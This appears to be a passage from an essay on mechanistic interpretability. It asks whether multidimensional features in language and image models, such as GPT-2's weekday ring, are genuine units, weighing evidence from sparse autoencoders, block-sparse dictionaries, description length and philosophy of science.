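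The curve also led to a successful prediction. After the researchers found one head that performs this rotation, they reasoned that the model would need others to curve the output. They found several, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line.

But the researchers doubt they would have found the curve without the features. They first tried to study the mechanism with only probes and interventions, and made little progress. At that point they didn't know that the model tracks the line width separately from the current count, or that it stores the width at the newline token. Features are also useful when nobody knows which quantity to plot. When the researchers studied how the model chooses the next word, they relied entirely on features.

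This case also weakens persistence as evidence for the atomic theory, because the counting features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes even though they divide up a continuous curve. If their ten directions lay within the six-dimensional subspace, any seven of them would be linearly dependent, so they would violate the atomic theory's condition whenever K is 4 or more.

### Distances along a curve

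If a model does represent a continuous quantity, the spacing of its values may be more informative than whether there are points between them. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. The set can be a single value (an atomic feature), a circle of dates, or a line of years. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that this direction changes continuously with the value. A line of values would then become an unbroken curve, and a circle would become a closed loop.

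For a finite set such as the seven days of the week, this hypothesis requires only that different days have different directions. Requiring continuity adds nothing unless the model also represents values between the days.

Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them. For small distances, this gives

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − cd²,

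where c is a positive constant. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so here it is about 2cd². A small step of length d between values therefore becomes a step of length √(2c) × d in activation space. Adding up many small steps shows that distances measured along the curve are proportional to distances between the values.

One test uses GPT-2's representations of the years of the 20th century. Modell and colleagues took the cluster from the original search and estimated distances along its curve by linking each point to its ten nearest neighbours. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the distances weren't proportional to the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart.

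They then measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. The correlation between the predicted distances and those along the curve was 0.99. For dates in an OpenAI embedding model, a plain circle gave a correlation of 0.97. The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the simpler one failed, so the result for years is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

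A set of overlapping one-dimensional features could produce the same distances, since their combined activations can also trace a smooth curve. But the atomic theory gives us no reason to expect this particular spacing, which would be natural if there were a single feature for "how long ago".

The two accounts have different implications for larger SAEs. Modell and colleagues conjecture that an SAE places its directions along the manifold, and that this explains much of the feature splitting in larger SAEs. If so, a larger SAE should divide a loop of dates more finely, and neighbouring directions should become more alike. On a flat ring, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with twelve directions and 0.99 with 48. If months are instead atomic features, the number of month directions should level off, and their similarity should stay the same or fall.

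The letter features that Peng and colleagues studied did become less alike, but letters are discrete. The counting features are a better test, and they don't clearly support either view. The same features appeared at different dictionary sizes, and when features did split, they split by line width. But a probe for the count was typically off by about five characters, so dividing the curve more finely in a larger dictionary may have had little benefit.

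## Do dictionaries of subspaces describe activations better than dictionaries of directions?

Since accuracy can't decide between a curve and a set of overlapping one-dimensional features, we can ask which description is shorter. Imagine sending the activation vectors to someone who doesn't have them, and count every bit in the message, including the bits for the dictionary. By this criterion, minimum description length, a plane is one feature if treating it as a unit makes the message shorter at the same accuracy. (Peng and colleagues use "description length" more narrowly, for a count of active features.)

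### The cost of a point on a circle

Suppose points can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and each must be reconstructed to within a distance ε = 0.1. A dictionary that stores the plane as two directions can encode each point as two coordinates rounded to a grid. Fifteen values per coordinate are enough, which takes 2 log₂ 15 = 7.81 bits. A dictionary of single directions can space them around the circle and encode each point as the index of the nearest one. Thirty-two directions are enough, which takes 5 bits. The intensity is always 1, so encoding it takes no bits.

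The second dictionary is larger, though. A direction in GPT-2 small has 768 components, so at about 13 bits each it takes 10,000 bits to store. If the data contain 200,000 points on the circle, each stored direction adds 0.05 bits per point. That makes 0.1 bits for the plane and 1.6 bits for 32 directions. The table gives the total bits per point, and its last column shows a third option, which stores the plane but sends only an angle:

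| Permitted error ε | Two coordinates | One of n directions | Angle in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.27 | 3.16 (n = 7) | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | 7.91 | 6.60 (n = 32) | 5.10 |
| 0.01 | 14.40 | 24.05 (n = 315) | 8.40 |

Single directions need fewer bits than two coordinates at the two coarser precisions, but far more at the finest. With ten times as many points, they would need fewer at all three, because more points would share the bits used to store the dictionary. The angle needs the fewest bits in every case, since two free coordinates waste bits on positions off the circle that never occur.

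If the intensity varies between 0 and 1, the two coordinates take as many bits as before, because the grid already covers the whole disk, but a description by single directions must now include the intensity too. At ε = 0.1, 38 directions with nine levels of intensity take 10.3 bits in total, more than the two coordinates take.

If only seven angles ever occur, as on a clean weekday ring, seven directions are enough at any precision. At ε = 0.01, specifying the day takes 2.81 bits, specifying one of 50 intensities takes 5.64, and the dictionary adds 0.35. This totals 8.8 bits, compared with 14.4 for two coordinates. Storing the plane once, with a list of seven angles inside it, would shorten the description by another quarter of a bit. On a clean ring, the description is therefore shorter with a separate direction for each day than with two free coordinates, while on a continuous ring of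 varying intensity it is shorter with the plane.

### What ordinary SAEs do with a circle

An ordinary SAE can represent a circle only with single directions, and its training loss doesn't measure description length in bits. Engels and colleagues trained two small SAEs on points spread uniformly around a circle. The SAE with two directions had to use both on every point. Since strengths can't be negative, it also needed a constant offset to centre the reconstructed circle. The other SAE's ten directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active on each point. Rotating all ten by the same angle would leave the loss unchanged, so the data don't determine their orientation.

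A larger SAE could keep adding directions to the same circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would crowd out other features. They assume that each direction serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then reduces to dividing N directions among the features so as to minimize

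Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N,

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of directions it receives, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss when it occurs. A simple on-or-off feature needs only one direction, so extra directions go to rarer features. On a feature manifold, each extra direction can reduce the loss a little more.

The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n directions reduce a feature's loss in proportion to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as

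N^((1+β)/(1+α)),

and the share of directions that find something new shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million directions found about 3 million features, so the single manifold took up about 97 million directions.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point has the same intensity, the loss for some spheres levelled off only after the SAE had used at least 10,000 directions. When the intensity varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about twice as many directions as the feature has dimensions. For a plane, that means four directions, a positive and a negative one along each axis. They consider this the best argument against the crowding problem, since real features such as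 GPT-2's weekday cone vary in intensity.

Their estimate of α is less convincing. They sorted the directions in two published SAEs by how often each was active, found that the frequencies fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these figures would make α negative, which is evidence against the crowding problem. They also warn that the frequencies of an SAE's directions may differ from those of the underlying features.

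### What counts as capturing a manifold?

Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs divide up manifolds in a language model. In their definition, an SAE captures a manifold M to precision ε if one fixed set S of directions satisfies

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M,

where the sum runs over the directions Dᵢ in S, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of each. The set S may contain no more directions than the manifold's flat space has dimensions. A circle, for example, may use two.

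This definition is strict for a circle centred on the origin. Two directions with non-negative strengths can produce only points in the wedge between them, so a full circle needs at least three directions. An ordinary SAE can meet the definition only if something shifts the circle away from the origin, as the constant offset did in the two-direction experiment.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can fall short of capturing a manifold. In *shattering*, different directions cover different stretches of the manifold, and few of them are active together. In *dilution*, many overlapping directions are active at once, but no small set accounts for the whole shape. They tested SAEs with 512 directions on artificial data made from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four directions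 were active per input. Fewer active directions led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions. The test manifolds included days, years, colours, ages and temperatures. For each manifold, they added SAE directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had captured a manifold, the explained variance would have levelled off once the number of directions matched the manifold's dimension. On average, the explained variance kept rising well past that point, which indicates dilution.

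The directions for years also suggest that a manifold may not be the smallest useful unit. Many of them responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Ten directions for the digits and ten for the decades could label every year in a century, with two active at a time. A dictionary that stored "year" as one block would hide this division.

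In a further comparison, individual directions matched poorly between different SAEs, but the geometry of each manifold was very similar across them. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs preserve this geometry. We should expect much of this similarity anyway, because all the SAEs were reconstructing the same activation vectors. It shows that the activations have this shape, but it doesn't show that the model treats the manifold as one feature.

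### How block-sparse featurizers work

A dictionary can also store subspaces directly. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, did this with block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks of equal size. Each block has b directions, and the featurizer turns a whole block on or off. The ideal objective is to minimize

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks),

where x is the activation vector, D is the dictionary, z lists the coordinates within every block, and λ sets the price of turning a block on. Once a block is on, all b of its coordinates can vary at no further penalty, and they can be negative. A point can therefore move all the way round a circle without a change in which blocks are active. Rotating the axes inside a block, and the coordinates with them, changes nothing in the objective, so the featurizer gives no special status to any direction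 within a block.

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally intractable, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations:

- The *Vanilla* version computes all the coordinates with a learned linear map and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms (the lengths of their coordinate vectors).
- The *Grassmannian* version selects blocks in the same way but makes the directions within each block perpendicular. It also uses the same directions to read the activation vector and to rebuild it.
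- The *Group Lasso* version shrinks the norm of every block and drops those that reach zero.

Blocks save bits mainly because there are fewer active items to identify. For example, if a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks are active, identifying the active blocks takes log₂ C(8192, 16) ≈ 164 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the same 24,576 directions are separate entries, identifying 48 active ones takes about 497 bits. Separate directions allow many more combinations, but they are worth the extra bits only if those additional combinations occur in the data.

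Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations, each the sum of four features drawn from a set of 128. Half the features were one-dimensional and half were curved manifolds. They matched each true feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's variance that block explained. The three block methods scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while an ordinary SAE scored about 0.53.

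The test favours blocks in two ways, however. The data follow the model from which Fel and colleagues derived the method. The scoring also counted only as many SAE directions as the true feature had dimensions, so an SAE that covered a circle accurately with ten directions would score badly because only two of them would count.

### The comparison in bits

The main comparison used DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, which produces an activation vector for each small patch of an image. To decide how accurate the descriptions should be, Fel and colleagues rounded the activation vectors increasingly coarsely and checked how well simple readouts still worked. Accuracy at classifying images and outlining objects barely fell until the rounded vectors explained only about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. The required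 precision therefore depends on the task, and the best dictionary can depend on the precision, as with the circle.

The description length of each activation vector is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks, encode their coordinates and correct the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary. Each comparison varied the block size b while keeping the total number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed. With a larger b, the coordinates and the dictionary take more bits, but there is less error to correct.

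At the 80% level, the Grassmannian version gave shorter descriptions with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block. For the Vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three dimensions, so in some settings no larger block did better than single directions. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

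Each method's single-direction baseline was the same method with b = 1. In the Grassmannian case, this baseline is more constrained than an ordinary SAE because it must encode and decode with the same directions. The Vanilla version is closer to an ordinary SAE, and its results favored blocks less strongly.

The calculation also ignores the shape of the points inside a block. The cost of each coordinate is

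½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ),

where σ² is the coordinate's variance when the block is active and δ is the permitted error. A ring, a filled disk, a round Gaussian cloud and the four corners of a square all cost the same if their variances match. The separability test treats these shapes very differently. The savings on DINOv3 are therefore evidence that certain directions tend to be active together, but not that their values lie on a curve or resist further splitting.

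### Choosing the size of a block

Fel and colleagues tried block sizes from 1 to 32 and dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks. Reconstruction improved whenever they increased the block size, the number of blocks or the number of active blocks, so accuracy alone would always favour the largest dictionary. Description length gives a best block size, which falls as the number of blocks grows. But this is a single size for the whole dictionary, so it can't show that weekdays need two dimensions and French needs one.

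In the artificial data, the true features had one, two or three dimensions. The best Vanilla featurizer recovered them well but got their sizes wrong, because it used blocks of four.

A block doesn't have to use all its dimensions, so Fel and colleagues also measured how many it uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the block's number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction. Even when blocks had 16 dimensions, the average stable rank stayed near three, and they conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional. But by the effective rank, another of their measures that gives more weight to minor directions, Grassmannian and Vanilla blocks with 16 dimensions used about ten of them. The apparent number of dimensions therefore depends heavily on how much weight a measure gives to minor directions.

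### Could a learned block be split further?

The objective allows a block to contain several features. For example, if latitude and longitude are independent but always active together, a dictionary with 8,192 entries could store them as one block, which takes 13 bits to name, or as two separate directions, which take 25. Merging them saves 12 bits every time a place is mentioned, unless the code exploits their co-occurrence in some other way. They then count as one feature by description length but as two by the separability test. The two criteria agree better on mixtures, because a block shared by two features that are never active together wastes bits on the inactive feature's coordinate, which is always zero.

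Earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, the activation goes around a ring once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Random noise of matching size put only 0.04% into each of the second and third planes, so those planes reflect real structure.

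The separability test would keep these planes together, because the angle in the first determines the position in the other two. The symmetry criterion would split them, because turning the curve rotates each plane separately. Fel and colleagues also suggest that some known neurons, whose responses repeat every 180 degrees, read only the second plane. If so, parts of the network use only a piece of what the dictionary treats as one unit.

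### Is better compression evidence of a unit in the network?

Like the separability index, the saving in bits depends on the data as well as the network. On a collection of French cookbooks, merging French and food into one block would save bits even if every later layer read them separately.

Fel and colleagues also offer evidence beyond compression. They rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun and found a block in DINOv3 whose strength followed the amount of light on the object, whatever the object was. They also trained a featurizer on SDXL, an image generator. Setting its block for pretzels to different values that had occurred in real activations changed the kind of pretzel SDXL drew. As with the weekday plane, neither result shows that the block is indivisible.

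Two controls would make the compression results more informative. The first is to train the same featurizers on a copy of the network with random weights. If blocks saved as many bits there, the saving would not reflect anything the network had learned. The second is to regroup a trained dictionary's directions into blocks at random, which would show how much of the saving depends on the particular groups.

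The comparison in bits also covers only an image model. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly if applied directly, because the structure of language may be hierarchical or change over time. Dalili and Mahdavi's six-dimensional entry for calendar terms in GPT-2 small could be one such hierarchy. A fairer comparison for language would let blocks vary in size and contain smaller blocks, and would count the bits needed to describe that arrangement.

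## Do the tests identify real entities or the analyst's choices?

Description length, like the separability index, can favour different answers for different data and levels of precision, so the answers may only reflect the analyst's choices. Engels and colleagues, who introduced the irreducibility tests, describe the weekday and month circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in calendar arithmetic, and they hope to discover the "ground truth" variables of language models. But they also concede that their measures return a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility, and that their theory may not be the best description of what models represent.

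Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- *Objectivity:* once we fix the permitted maps, the data and the threshold, the verdict is a matter of fact.
- *Privilege:* some choices of maps, data and threshold are better than others, for reasons that don't depend on the analyst's preferences.
- *Existence:* a subspace that passes the test is a unit in the network, and would be one even if nobody had run the test.

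The separability index is objective, since anyone who searches over rotations of the ideal heptagon will find the same value, 1.95 bits. But a quantity can be exact without being important. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point has a precise location but is of no use to any science.

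Privileged settings don't guarantee that a unit is real either. Suppose rotations are the right maps for the residual stream and the training text is the right data. Seven unrelated features, scattered around a plane and active one at a time, could still get a high separability index and be counted as one unit. Conversely, a unit could exist without any privileged settings, for instance if a subspace passed the test under every reasonable choice of maps and data.

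Researchers also use "real" in a weaker sense, to mean that a feature is connected with some outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests SAE features with model-X knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the relationships among the real ones but have no further connection with the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it does sufficiently better than its imitation, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. A weekday direction could pass this test whether it was a complete feature or only part of a circular one.

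### Agreement between independent methods

One argument for realism is that an illusion produced by one method rarely appears when we use a different one. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. For example, we can both see and feel the edges of a table. Eronen, in *Robust Realism for the Life Sciences*, bases a form of realism on this idea, arguing that we are justified in believing something is real if there are several independent ways to detect it.

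Wimsatt supports the idea with simple probability. If an argument has m steps and each fails independently with probability p, the argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. Five steps that are each 90% reliable therefore give an argument that is 59% reliable. But if m independent arguments support the same conclusion and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m. With five such arguments, each 60% reliable, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%.

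The search for irreducible features in GPT-2 could reach a wrong conclusion through an error in any of its five steps, which are clustering, reconstruction, projection, scoring and interpretation. There is broader support for the claim that the days of the week form a ring, because they also appear in calendar order in raw activations and in several models.

These lines of evidence are only partly independent. Principal components helped produce most of the pictures, and the researchers knew which shape they were looking for. Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", which occurs when methods that seem independent share a source of error. If there is a 10% chance that a shared step misleads every method, adding more methods can't reduce the risk of error below 10%.

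The evidence for the ring is much more robust than the evidence that it is a single unit. The claim that it is indivisible would be robust only if the statistical, symmetry, intervention and compression criteria all supported it, and they don't. The weekly shifts make the ideal plane irreducible, but seven separate directions describe a clean ring in fewer bits than two free coordinates, and the published interventions are compatible with both accounts.

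When tests disagree, Wimsatt's procedure also includes finding the conditions under which a result holds and explaining why it fails elsewhere. For example, evenly spaced months have a lower separability index than days because of how the corners of an even-sided polygon line up, not because months are less of a unit.

A similar problem arises for features in general. *The Story So Far*, a short history of interpretability, reports that different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't find a single canonical set of features. Some directions persist across SAEs of different sizes, but a smooth circle can also produce persistent directions.

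### Using the feature as a tool

The philosopher Ian Hacking based realism on what experimenters can do. His *Representing and Intervening* (1983) describes a search for quarks, which have fractional electric charges. The experimenters suspended a tiny niobium ball in a magnetic field and gradually changed its charge. A friend told Hacking that they did this by spraying the ball with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real."

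The experimenters in this story use electrons as tools to find out about quarks. Accordingly, Miller, in *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?*, interprets Hacking's view as being that unobservable entities are real if scientists carefully manipulate them to study other phenomena. Miller finds the argument for this view elusive and offers five readings. On one, the success of the manipulations would be a miracle if the entities didn't exist. On another, the entities are indispensable to the practice. On a third, Hacking doesn't offer an argument at all.

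By this standard, researchers would have to show that the weekday ring affects the answer and also use the ring to learn about something else. Engels and colleagues came close when they edited the ring in successive layers, because the way the effect faded helped to show when the computation stops relying on the token that names the starting day.

Even so, the argument doesn't establish which description of the ring is correct. An edit that moves the point from Monday to Tuesday also weakens a Monday direction, strengthens a Tuesday direction and changes the two coordinates. An experimenter could also change either coordinate separately. If being able to manipulate something makes it real, then the ring, the seven directions and the two coordinates could all be real.

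Philosophers have had a related dispute about representations in the brain. Bence Nanay argued that we should accept that neural representations exist because neuroscientists manipulate them, regardless of their role in any theory. A critic replied that these manipulations aren't independent of theory in the way Hacking's argument requires. The same objection applies to the circular probe. Engels and colleagues fitted it to seven points on a circle that they had specified in advance, so the theory that the days form a circle helped determine what they manipulated.

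### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett's "mild realism" falls between treating patterns as concrete objects and treating them as illusions. On this view, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described in less space than a complete item-by-item list, even if no one has found that description.

His main example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. An underlying pattern of black and white bars, which Dennett calls "bar code", determines the colours, but random noise changes some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 225 dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and then identify the exceptions, which takes about

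log₂ C(900, 225) = 725 bits,

plus a small number of bits to describe the bars and say how many exceptions there are. The bars are therefore a real pattern, even with 25% noise. If half the dots are wrong, identifying the exceptions takes about 895 bits, and the extra information pushes the total above 900. Describing the bars no longer saves anything, even though the program that made the picture started with them.

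The weekday ring easily passes this test. Listing every component of a weekday point in GPT-2 small would take about 10,000 bits, while all the coding schemes compared earlier take fewer than 25. But those schemes include single directions, pairs of coordinates and angles, and each describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Passing the test therefore doesn't make the plane the only real unit.

Dennett accepts this kind of result. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and expects fewer. Both can make money, and they may disagree about which items are pattern and which are noise. In Dennett's view, there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them right. The choice can depend on how much the errors cost and how hard each pattern is to use.

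Dennett's criterion is a form of realism about patterns, but it can accept several rival descriptions. It therefore falls short of what Engels and colleagues hope for, which is a set of "ground truth" variables that would rule out rivals.

A test based on compression also needs a limit on how we interpret the system. Some philosophers have proposed that a system contains a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This would limit the elaborate alignment maps that can match almost any algorithm to a network. The analyst would still have to choose a programming language, which affects the program's length.

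### Choosing the terms of the description

McAllister notes that Dennett proposed economy of description and projectability as criteria for distinguishing real patterns from spurious ones. A pattern is projectable if we can reasonably extend it to new cases. The term comes from Nelson Goodman, who argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that classification depends on the predicates we choose.

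Goodman invented the word "grue" and defined it relative to some future date. An object is grue if we examine it before that date and it is green, or if we don't examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

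Goodman argued that whether "grue" is artificial depends on which terms we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we have to mention a date to define "grue", which makes it seem artificial. But if "bleen" means blue before that date and green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. To that person, "green" would be the artificial term.

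The coordinates of a disk raise the same difficulty. We saw that x and y are dependent, but that x is independent of z, the relative height of a point on its vertical chord. In terms of the usual coordinates,

z = ½ + y / (2√(1 − x²)).

This looks like an artificial variable designed to make the test succeed. But someone who started with x and z would define y as

y = (2z − 1)√(1 − x²),

and would see y as the artificial variable. The distribution of points can't tell us which pair to start with.

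Goodman's solution was that we project "green" and not "grue" because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have successfully used it, and terms that apply to the same things, in many past predictions. A sceptic about irreducibility takes this to confirm that the tests reflect human habits. On this view, analysts find straight axes, rotations and circles natural because they learned to use them.

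A realist can reply that the network also restricts the choice. Its layers add vectors and multiply them by matrices, so linear combinations play a part in its computation that z does not. If later layers repeatedly read the same two coordinates, an analyst has a reason to prefer them that doesn't come from human habit. This supports the privilege claim for a particular computation, but the dimensions the network reads don't determine which collection of texts to use or how many bits should count as "separable".

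The concession by Engels and colleagues is mainly about that last choice. The two indices aren't subjective once we fix the procedure, but the theory doesn't specify how much dependence is enough for a single feature. The exact cutoff wouldn't matter much if most clusters scored close to zero and a few scored far higher, but with a continuous spread of scores, moving it would change the number of features.

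### Can a relative fact be a discovery?

We can still learn something about the network from a test result that depends on the analyst's choices. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second. The passenger's speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and about 31 relative to the ground. We can measure both speeds and be wrong about either, even though neither is the "real" speed.

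Irreducibility may be relative in the same way. The slanted parallelogram splits under invertible linear maps but not under rotations, and both facts hold whichever class of maps the analyst prefers. Similarly, across data, we can discover that a split holds in news and fiction but fails in computer code without deciding which kind of text is best.

One frame of reference can also be more useful than another, depending on what we want to explain. We would use a passenger's speed relative to the train to work out how soon they will reach the next carriage, and their speed relative to the ground to work out how soon they will reach the next town. Similarly, the right description of the weekday plane may depend on whether we are explaining a circuit that does calendar arithmetic or one that checks whether offices are open.

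But we can't convert verdicts about irreducibility from one class of maps to another the way we can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to the other if we know the train's speed. The uniform disk and the parallelogram, for instance, get the same verdict under rotations but different verdicts under linear maps, so the first verdict doesn't determine the second.

Dennett raises a similar objection to Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The scales give different numbers for the same temperature but never conflict. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can. In his example, two interpretations of the same person are equally successful overall but make opposite predictions about a momentous decision. One will be right on that occasion, but the other may do better on the next.

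A shared rotation and seven separate readouts can describe the weekday plane equally well, just as two temperature scales can describe the same temperature. But they are rival hypotheses about the network, because experiments on the later layers, such as retraining only the answers for Tuesday, could tell them apart.

Some philosophers argue that realism can accommodate several descriptions. Wu and Jiang (2026) hold that idealization and pluralism are consistent with capturing patterns that don't depend on any mind. They are writing about active inference, a theory of perception and action, but their reasoning could also apply to features. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* gives the observer a larger role. It connects minimum description length to theories of how people learn to predict their sensory data, and arrives at a structuralist and Kantian view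 in which our everyday picture of the world represents a structure present in those data. Applied to networks, this view would allow the ring to be a real structure in the activations while leaving open whether the network treats it as one thing.

### Integral and separable dimensions in psychology

Psychologists faced a similar question about whether people perceive properties such as hue, brightness and size as separate dimensions. Wendell Garner called two dimensions *integral* if people process them together and *separable* if people can attend to one and ignore the other. The size and brightness of a shape are usually separable, while the brightness and saturation (vividness) of a single patch of colour are usually integral.

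In a classic experiment, *Integrality of Stimulus Dimensions in Various Types of Information Processing* (1970), Garner and Gary Felfoldy asked people to sort cards into two piles as quickly as possible. The cards showed chips of colour that differed in brightness, saturation or both. When people sorted by brightness, for example, the saturation could stay constant, vary along with the brightness, or vary independently of it. The researchers also tried putting the two properties on separate chips on the same card:

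| What the other property did | Both properties on one chip | One property on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed constant | Baseline | Baseline |
| Varied together with the relevant one | Faster | About the same |
| Varied independently | Slower | About the same |

With a single chip, people benefited from the extra information when brightness and saturation varied together, but couldn't ignore the irrelevant property when it varied independently. With two chips, both effects largely disappeared. Whether brightness and saturation are integral therefore depends on how the stimulus combines them.

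Garner didn't rely on sorting speed alone. In 1956, Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen had argued for *converging operations*, a set of experiments chosen so that together they rule out alternative explanations. Judgments of similarity provided another operation. Suppose two stimuli differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on the other. For integral dimensions, people's judgments tend to follow the straight-line distance:

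√(3² + 4²) = 5.

For separable dimensions, they tend to follow the sum of the differences:

3 + 4 = 7.

Rotating the axes changes the sum but not the straight-line distance. If we rotated them so that the whole difference lay along one axis, the sum would fall from 7 to 5. Judgments that follow the sum therefore suggest that particular axes are special, while judgments that follow the straight-line distance don't single out any.

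These operations also revealed cases between the two categories, with differences that a single "integrality" score would hide. In experiments with speech sounds, irrelevant changes in pitch slowed people down when they classified consonants, but irrelevant changes in the consonant had little effect on how quickly they classified pitch. With pairs of parentheses, people had trouble ignoring one parenthesis but gained no speed when both varied together.

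Later researchers questioned whether integral dimensions lack special axes. Robert Melara and Lawrence Marks (1990) studied properties of sound, such as pitch and loudness, that interfere with each other in sorting tasks. They rotated the axes along which the sounds varied and found that people did better with the original dimensions than with mixtures of them. So two dimensions can interact strongly and still be the natural ones to use.

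Gregory Ashby and James Townsend made a more fundamental criticism in *Varieties of Perceptual Independence* (1986). They pointed out that the same stimulus produces slightly different perceptions on different occasions, and they separated three properties that earlier tests could confuse:

- *Perceptual independence:* across repeated presentations of one stimulus, the two perceived values are statistically independent.
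- *Perceptual separability:* changing one property of the stimulus doesn't alter how people perceive the other.
- *Decisional separability:* the cutoff that a person uses for one property doesn't depend on the perceived value of the other.

Slower sorting could result from a failure of either kind of separability, so it doesn't show whether the interaction is in perception or in the decision. In 2013, Noah Silbert and Robin Thomas found that even a full mathematical model can have this problem. In the standard Gaussian version, a failure of decisional separability can't be identified from people's responses, because a linear change of coordinates can make slanted cutoffs perpendicular and change the perceptual distributions so that the predicted responses stay the same.

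The statistical test for neural networks uses the same equation as perceptual independence, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), but applies it across different inputs instead of repeated presentations of one input. Its result therefore describes the texts and how the network encodes them more than it describes the network's decisions. The interventions are closer to tests of decisional separability, because they show how later layers use the coordinates. The two kinds of test can disagree without either being wrong.

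Garner's work is an encouraging precedent for realists, because the tests found stable differences that didn't depend on what experimenters called the dimensions. But finding them took several operations, and the simple division into integral and separable dimensions was later revised.

### Does a network have to consist of features?

All of this assumes there is a feature to find. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use "feature" for individual neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and parts of circuits. These are all internal units on which researchers can intervene. The paper attributes the ambiguity to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. If so, choosing better maps for an irreducibility test won't resolve it.

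Philosophers of interpretability disagree about how real features must be. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable, about the model itself, and "ontic", meaning they consist of real physical entities. They contrast ontic explanations with "epistemic" ones, which may be useful rules of thumb but may have little basis in reality. By this definition, a test result that reflected only the analyst's choice of coordinates would not belong in a mechanistic explanation, although it could still be useful for prediction.

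*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a model has conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions in its internal space and learns connections between different cases. The weekday ring is awkward for this account because it could involve seven directions, and so perhaps seven concepts, or a single concept that varies around a circle. But the paper's broader argument doesn't obviously depend on the number of concepts, since a multidimensional feature could also connect different cases.

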